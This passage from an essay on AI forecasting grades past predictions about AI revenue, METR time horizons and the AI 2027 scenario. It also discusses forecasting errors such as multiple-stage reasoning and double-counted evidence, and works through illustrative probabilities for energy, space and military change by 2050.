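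The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error, but they also underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold. If they had started from the right figure and assumed that revenue would triple, they would still have predicted only about $19 billion.

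### Discounting what company leaders say

When people who run AI companies forecast how long something will take, Todd suggests multiplying their figure by between one and three. A forecast of six months becomes a range of six to 18 months.

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September 2026, 18 months after the forecast. That timing only just fits Todd's rule, although other companies may take longer, and Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier.

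By August 2026 the Ledger had settled five forecasts and counted one success, the Olympiad gold medal. The misses included predictions by two company leaders. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate ordinary predictions are.

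Anthropic also said in March 2025 that it expected extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Under Todd's rule, that two-year wait could become as much as six years, which would move the date to early 2031, though he derived the rule from much shorter waits. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to clearly disprove Anthropic's forecast by mid-2027. It also forecast, more modestly, that AI in early 2027 would usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours by March 2026, so this forecast was too cautious, at least on METR's tasks.

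### A forecast overtaken in weeks

The expert panel's forecast looked too cautious even sooner. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring 2026 survey on 20 April, the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The institute asked how long this horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

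Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. The panellists seem to have extended the old trend after a faster one had begun. Cotra made a milder version of the same mistake in Planned Obsolescence, though she had come third among 421 forecasters for 2025. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours by November.

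The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. That is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, so the experts were allowing nearly two years for each. Starting from the May result, the horizon would reach eight hours in about October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or February 2027 if it doubled every seven. The experts' short-term and long-term answers don't fit together well.

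The panellists forecast slower progress on METR's measure than actually occurred. Their caution makes more sense as a guess about how useful AI will be at work, since Naam found much shorter time horizons for real tasks inside OpenAI than benchmark scores suggest.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has one of the best-documented records, because its members publish numerical forecasts, revise them often and grade them. Kokotajlo already had a good reputation before *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't check the date of his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years.

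In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual AI progress with their scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so on that measure progress was about a third as fast as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Overall, they estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

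These percentages depend on which measures count. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up AI gives researchers, which drives the whole scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level in the first grading. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI probably did improve a lot in the nine months between, but such a large change also shows that the speed-up is very hard to estimate.

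The scenario did worse on politics. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues think this didn't happen because they would have heard about it. AI companies also had weaker security than the scenario assumed. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, which rose much less than predicted, according to the survey Lifland and colleagues had chosen to measure it.

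### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the forecasters' past medians for AGI, by which it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI:

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
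| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The wait for AI that Kokotajlo forecast shrank from 52 years to five, and Lifland's shrank from 39 to nine. Both men moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, when progress was slower than they had expected. In spring 2026 they moved them about a year and a half earlier, and by November everyone on the team gave at least a 35% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

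The forecasters' dates may have moved earlier partly because they changed what they were forecasting. Before August 2026, their published notes implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, such as governments holding AI back. But the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some were assuming no slowdown. Since then, all their dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as the technology allows, which would make the dates earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown.

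Their model was also badly surprised. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. METR's report then persuaded the team that it was. Suppose someone had fully trusted the model's 4%, and thought METR had an 80% chance of reporting so large a speed-up if it was real and a 15% chance if it wasn't. After the report, that person should have put the chance of a real speed-up at:

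> (0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 18%

The team accepted METR's figure and looked for mistakes in the model. That is reasonable, since forecasters should doubt a model when good evidence contradicts it. But it also means that the model's new date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, February 2027, deserves little weight, because the team got it by keeping only simulations that had been very unlikely under the model.

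Lifland's adjustments show how hard it is to grade a forecast before its date arrives. In April 2025, his model forecast an AI somewhat better than the Automated Coder for December 2028. He chose 2030 in case the model was wrong, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 was the better forecast. Three months later, he expected the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### Slower change in the physical world

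Forecasts about work outside the computer have mostly predicted change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. AI now helps read many scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for mistakes.

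Self-driving cars are a closer comparison for robots. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in part of one city, with an employee in each car. Its competitor Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was giving about 250,000 rides a week by spring 2025, a tiny share of the hundreds of millions of car trips Americans make each day. Replacing ordinary drivers is taking much longer than getting a car to drive itself did.

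Forecasts from the 2022 tournament showed the same problem in climate technology within two years. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, 0.01 million tonnes. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kg, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

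AI companies' revenue could grow quickly because customers can use a new model immediately, while hospitals and taxi companies also have to deal with rare failures that could kill someone. But physical technologies don't always arrive later than forecast. Solar power, for example, grew much faster than official projections. Factories will probably make robots in much the same way as solar panels, but making robots reliable will probably take about as long as it does for self-driving cars.

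### From 18 months to 25 years

Someone who predicted AI progress well in 2025 and 2026 deserves more trust about 2027, but it's much less clear that they deserve more trust about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. Among the 421 forecasters for 2025, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. So we can't yet tell from the scores which group to believe about the long run.

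The recent successes are also not fully independent of each other. Mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue all rose partly because the same training methods kept working, so a forecaster who correctly guessed that they would could be right on a dozen questions. Outcomes in 2050 will also depend on many things that 18 months of benchmark scores haven't tested, including robots, mines and governments.

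Many specialists find it hard to forecast AI even one year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year. By its own grading, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000 were much more accurate about computers than about other subjects, so anyone who had checked only the computer forecasts would have trusted the rest far too much.

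A better test will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been too cautious about AI progress in their eight-year forecasts as well as their three-year ones.

### Whether opinion has overcorrected

By late 2026 many people were moving their AI forecasts much earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks earlier dates are justified, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the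 default, and thinks much of the change comes from people catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before.

Tadepalli thinks people are revising their views too quickly. He doubts how much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI, and he also points to Google DeepMind. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many people, including him, thought it could no longer compete. Then Gemini 4 models caught up, although the company's internal models were supposedly weaker. If AI's help with research now decided who leads, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind.

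A third company catching up quickly is decent evidence against one company having a runaway lead, but weaker evidence against fast progress overall, since it also means that AI is improving fast. DeepMind may also have had better internal models than outsiders thought.

The move to earlier dates since January 2026 seems right, but the jump in November was probably somewhat too large. Forecasters relied heavily on one report about one company, with most of the key evidence redacted. Only a year earlier, a few slow months had misled Kokotajlo and Lifland into moving their dates later, and short-term news can probably mislead forecasters towards earlier dates too. Still, people who have discounted fast AI progress since 2022 have usually been wrong, so forecasters shouldn't return to the dates they gave in 2025.

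An error of a few years in the arrival date of AI matters less to a forecast for 2050 than one might expect from the debate about it. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in 2032 instead of 2027, 18 years remain before 2050. If robots then take ten years longer than expected to become reliable, only eight years remain, which is barely enough for automated industry to raise the world's electricity generation tenfold.

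## Combining the steps into a probability for 2050

A forecaster who has a spread of arrival dates for the AI, and some idea of how long each domain would then take to change, can combine the two. For each possible arrival year, multiply the chance that the AI arrives in that year by the chance that the domain changes by 2050 if it does. Then add up the results:

> P(D) = Σ P(A = y) × P(D | A = y)

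Here D is the change in the domain, A is the year the AI arrives, and y runs through every year up to 2050. A final entry covers the case where the AI arrives after 2050 or never, which matters for changes that could happen without advanced AI.

If the lag is fixed, the probability that the domain changes in time is just the chance that the AI arrives early enough. With a lag of 11 years, it has to arrive by the end of 2039.

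### Two sets of arrival dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A straight line between those two points gives 31% by 2045. The panel's quartiles don't go earlier than 2039, so the 5% by 2030 in the table below is illustrative.

The AI Futures Project is much more bullish. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, with a midpoint of 50%. The table extends this with illustrative figures of 70% by 2030, 85% by 2039, 88% by 2045 and 90% by 2050. It leaves 10% for later dates because the team distrusts very confident forecasts. In August the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

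| Lag | The AI must arrive by | Expert panel | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | 40% | 90% |
| 5 years | 2045 | 31% | 88% |
| 11 years | 2039 | 20% | 85% |
| 20 years | 2030 | 5% | 70% |

An 11-year lag alone halves the panel's figure but lowers the other by only five percentage points. With a 20-year lag, the two differ by a factor of 14. The arrival date therefore matters most to people who expect the physical world to change slowly.

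The two sets of dates are for different milestones, and neither milestone includes physical work. The lag therefore has to cover both the time to make robots useful and the time to build things with them.

### Three claims about 2050

These claims have thresholds that someone could check:

- **Energy:** in 2050 the world generates at least ten times as much electricity as in 2025.
- **Space:** at the end of 2050, at least 10% of the world's AI computing, measured by the power it uses, is in orbit.
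- **Military power:** by the end of 2050, one nuclear-armed state has forced another to give up its nuclear weapons without suffering a nuclear strike.

For energy, an 11-year lag could mean three years to make robots capable of all industrial work and eight for automated industry to multiply electricity tenfold. A 20-year lag would allow 12 years for the robots. A five-year lag is barely plausible, because the first doubling alone takes about four years in Binder's model. Orbital computing could change faster because it needs far less new industry, and it might reach 10% without advanced AI if launches become cheap enough. Nuclear deterrence makes the military claim very unlikely however long the lag.

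All the chances in this table are illustrative:

| Claim | 5-year lag | 11-year lag | 20-year lag | Later or never | Chance by 2050 if AI doesn't cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Space | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Military power | 2% | 2% | 1% | 95% | 1% |

To get the answer for energy, multiply the chance of each lag by the chance that the AI arrives early enough for it. With the panel's dates:

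> 0.05 × 31% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.30 × 5% = 8%

This is the same sum as before, grouped by lag instead of by arrival year. With the AI Futures Project's dates, it comes to 47%. For space, AI causes the change in time with a probability of 11% or 42%, and the remaining probability gets a further 20% chance:

| Claim | With the panel's dates | With the AI Futures Project's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8% | 47% |
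| Space | 29% | 53% |
| Military power | 2% | 5% |

The choice of arrival dates changes the energy figure by a factor of almost six, but the space figure by a factor of less than two. For predicting whether computing will move into orbit, it is therefore probably more useful to study Starship's heat shield than AI timelines.

### Links that move together

Multiplying separate estimates for each step can give the wrong probability when the steps depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and reliable robots a 40% chance by 2040. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of both. But the 40% might be an average of 70% if the AI arrives by 2035 and 10% if it doesn't. The chance of both is then 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%.

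The second number has to be the chance of robots given that the AI has already arrived, so the forecaster has to imagine that world. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, they gave higher estimates, with medians of 20.5% and 18%. Assuming that AI could beat people at day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, because many already expected that by 2027. Forecasters who assume an earlier step has happened should change their probability for a later one only as much as the earlier step would surprise them.

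If AI arrives in 2028 rather than 2045, there will be more time left before 2050, but the lag may be longer because there will be far fewer robots and robot factories at the start. The estimates above use the same lags for every arrival date, which probably makes the 47% for energy a little too high.

### Too many steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, uses this case to warn that nearly anything looks improbable if you divide it into enough stages.

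Kaufman (2016), in a post also called *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, quotes the main diagnosis from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. At each stage, the forecaster must assume that all the earlier stages succeeded and revise the estimate accordingly. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. People also tend to avoid probabilities above 90%, even for steps that deserve them.

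Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the formula at the start of this section does it too, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. The errors come from bad probability estimates, and they get worse as more steps are added.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give the best example for AI. They entered a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45%, and they answered 0.4%. By transformative AGI they mean AI, with robots, that does most human work for less than $25 an hour. Their ten steps are:

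| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
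| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that theirs are properly conditional. For example, they raised their estimates for chip factories and power plants because a world close to AGI would build them faster. They also raised their estimate of the risk of war, because a country that saw a rival about to get AGI might attack.

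On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* replied that the steps can make up for each other, as when very efficient algorithms offset expensive chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. One of the paper's authors denied making this mistake, again saying that the probabilities are conditional. The critic later conceded that the paper's estimate of running costs allows for much better algorithms, but still couldn't see what the first two steps added.

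The ten steps in the list have a geometric mean of about 58% and multiply to 0.4%. If the mean were 80%, the result would be 11%, so a moderate bias repeated across all ten steps changes the answer 27-fold. Even if we treat the first three steps, which concern the AI itself, as certain, the other seven multiply to only 10%. Recent progress in AI is therefore a good reason to reject the 0.4%, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about robots, factories and war.

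*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is to overestimate an event's probability by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes to a tenfold rise in electricity, each with a 10% chance, would give a 65% chance that at least one works. But if solar farms, reactors and orbital power all depend on the same robots, the true figure could be close to 10%. A direct estimate of the final event's probability is a useful check on either kind of list, because if the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong.

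### Evidence counted twice

Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for their new dates. Cotra based her warning about superintelligence within a year on the same report, and she thanks Lifland and Kokotajlo for comments on her draft. The two forecasts together are therefore little more than one piece of evidence.

Counting the same evidence more than once can cause a large error. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2030, then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if that is true as if it is false. The forecaster should raise the chance to 56%. Counting the report again for each of two people who repeat it would raise the chance to 92%.

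A single team's methods can also agree because the same people chose the inputs. In August Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same answer "independently", and he became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three separate teams.

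### Slowdowns, wars and crashes

To allow for a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project's dates leave out, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely it is and how long it would last. Using the illustrative dates above, a two-year delay lowers the energy estimate from 47% to 42%, while a ten-year delay lowers it to 20%. With a 30% chance of the ten-year delay:

> 0.7 × 47% + 0.3 × 20% = 39%

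The chance of a slowdown depends on the arrival date. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If AI turns out to be much less capable than they think, governments and companies will have less reason to pause. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely a slowdown is if AI is advancing as fast as they expect.

The panel's dates shouldn't get the same reduction. The experts gave their overall view of when AGI would arrive, so they may already have allowed for regulation, and taking off another 30% would count it twice.

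Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show one way to estimate the risk that a shock delays AGI. They assume that a severe depression comes once every 200 years, which is about a 10% chance in 20 years, and that it has a 50% chance of pushing AGI past 2043, so the risk is 5%. They put the risk from war at 30%, largely because an invasion of Taiwan, or the sanctions that followed, would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. They consider five possible causes of delay and estimate only a 38% chance of avoiding all of them.

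That seems too pessimistic for a forecast about 2050, because delayed work could still finish in time. If a crash sets everything back by five years, AI that would have arrived in 2028 arrives in 2033, which leaves 17 years for building. But a crash would affect more than one step, because investors who stop paying for data centres would probably stop paying for robot factories too. War could delay AI chips and still speed up the military use of existing AI. Working through all the steps with and without the shock is better than taking a fixed percentage off the final probability.

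### Weighting the rival forecasts

A forecaster who can't choose between two sets of dates can give each a weight and average the resulting probabilities. The AI Futures Project does something similar in its model, where each forecaster weights the three methods. Averaging the probabilities is much safer than averaging the dates, because a forecaster torn between 2028 and 2060 would get 2044, a year that is unlikely under either forecast.

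The weights should depend on how well each side predicted what has happened since. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes. AI did this in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis. If the chance is the same each year, the experts' 60% amounts to about 6% a year. If a more bullish forecaster would have given 25% a year (an illustrative figure), weights that started equal should shift to about 80 to 20 in that forecaster's favour.

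That is too big a change for our purposes, because proofs are unusually easy to check. There are also reasonable views in between. Mowshowitz expects very fast progress but says it wouldn't shock him if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. An illustrative weight of 60% on the AI Futures Project's dates, after the allowance for a slowdown, and 40% on the panel's gives:

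| Claim | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Energy | 26% |
| Space | 42% |
| Military power | 4% |

Changing one input at a time shows which of them the energy estimate depends on most:

| Input | Setting used | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that tenfold growth follows the AI within 20 years | 60% | 13% (if 30%) | 40% (if 90%) |
| Weight on the AI Futures Project's dates | 60% | 14% (if 20%) | 36% (if 90%) |
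| Lag, if the growth follows | Mixed | 19% (if always 20 years) | 33% (if always 11 years) |
| Chance of a ten-year slowdown | 30% | 22% (if 60%) | 31% (if zero) |

The biggest uncertainty is whether highly capable AI would lead to the growth at all. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what such AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would come.

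In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger and colleagues asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots that can work in any factory. In that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. Even 7% a year from 2025 would make the economy only 5.4 times as large by 2050. A forecaster who shares this view might give electricity a 10% chance of growing tenfold after the AI arrives, which would cut the combined estimate from 26% to 4%.

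The economists pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they had spread, and that power plants and factories take years to build. These are good reasons to expect long lags. Some also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, but this is weaker evidence because none of those economies could manufacture workers. A 7% upper limit seems too low for a world with the robots that Karger and colleagues describe.

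Other researchers expect much more growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Using 50% instead of 60% would lower the energy estimate to 22%. Defensible estimates therefore range from a few percent to about 40%, and a forecaster who gives 26% should publish the inputs with it.

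### What to check by 2030

Some evidence will come in well before 2050. Suppose, for illustration, that factories have a 60% chance of making at least two million humanoid robots in 2030 if the fast view is right, and a 5% chance if the slow view is right. If they make that many, the weight on the fast view should rise from 60% to 95%, and the energy estimate from 26% to 37%. If they don't, the weight should fall to 39% and the estimate to 20%.

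Coding ability will be less informative. In the slowest of Karger and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, but the best models can already do much longer tasks on METR's tests. Robots' abilities will be more informative, because robots can unload dishwashers in some homes in the slow scenario and help in any home or factory in the rapid one.

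World electricity use will also respond late, so ordinary growth until 2030 would be only weak evidence against the fast view. But it would require faster growth afterwards. If electricity use grows by 3% a year until 2030, it will then have to grow by 11.4% a year for 20 years to reach ten times its 2025 level by 2050.

The thresholds below are illustrative, except for the dates in the slow column of the first row, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The fast view combines the AI Futures Project's dates with short lags, and the slow view combines the panel's dates with long lags.

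| Observation | Fast view expects | Slow view expects |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | By early 2027 | 2028 (superforecasters) or 2030 (experts) |
| AI ability beyond coding | AI runs long research, legal and engineering projects that experts judge as good as their own | AI does well where a computer can check the answer, and people still direct and correct most other work |
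| Humanoid robots made in 2030 | At least 2 million, mostly for paid physical work | Fewer than 500,000, many for research and display |
| What robots can do in 2030 | Most jobs in an unfamiliar factory | A few household and warehouse tasks in prepared settings |
| SpaceX's own launch cost per kg in 2030 | $100 or less, with ships flying ten or more times | More than $250, with ships rarely flying twice |
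| Growth in world electricity use in 2030 | 5% or more, with orders for power equipment rising much faster | About 3% |
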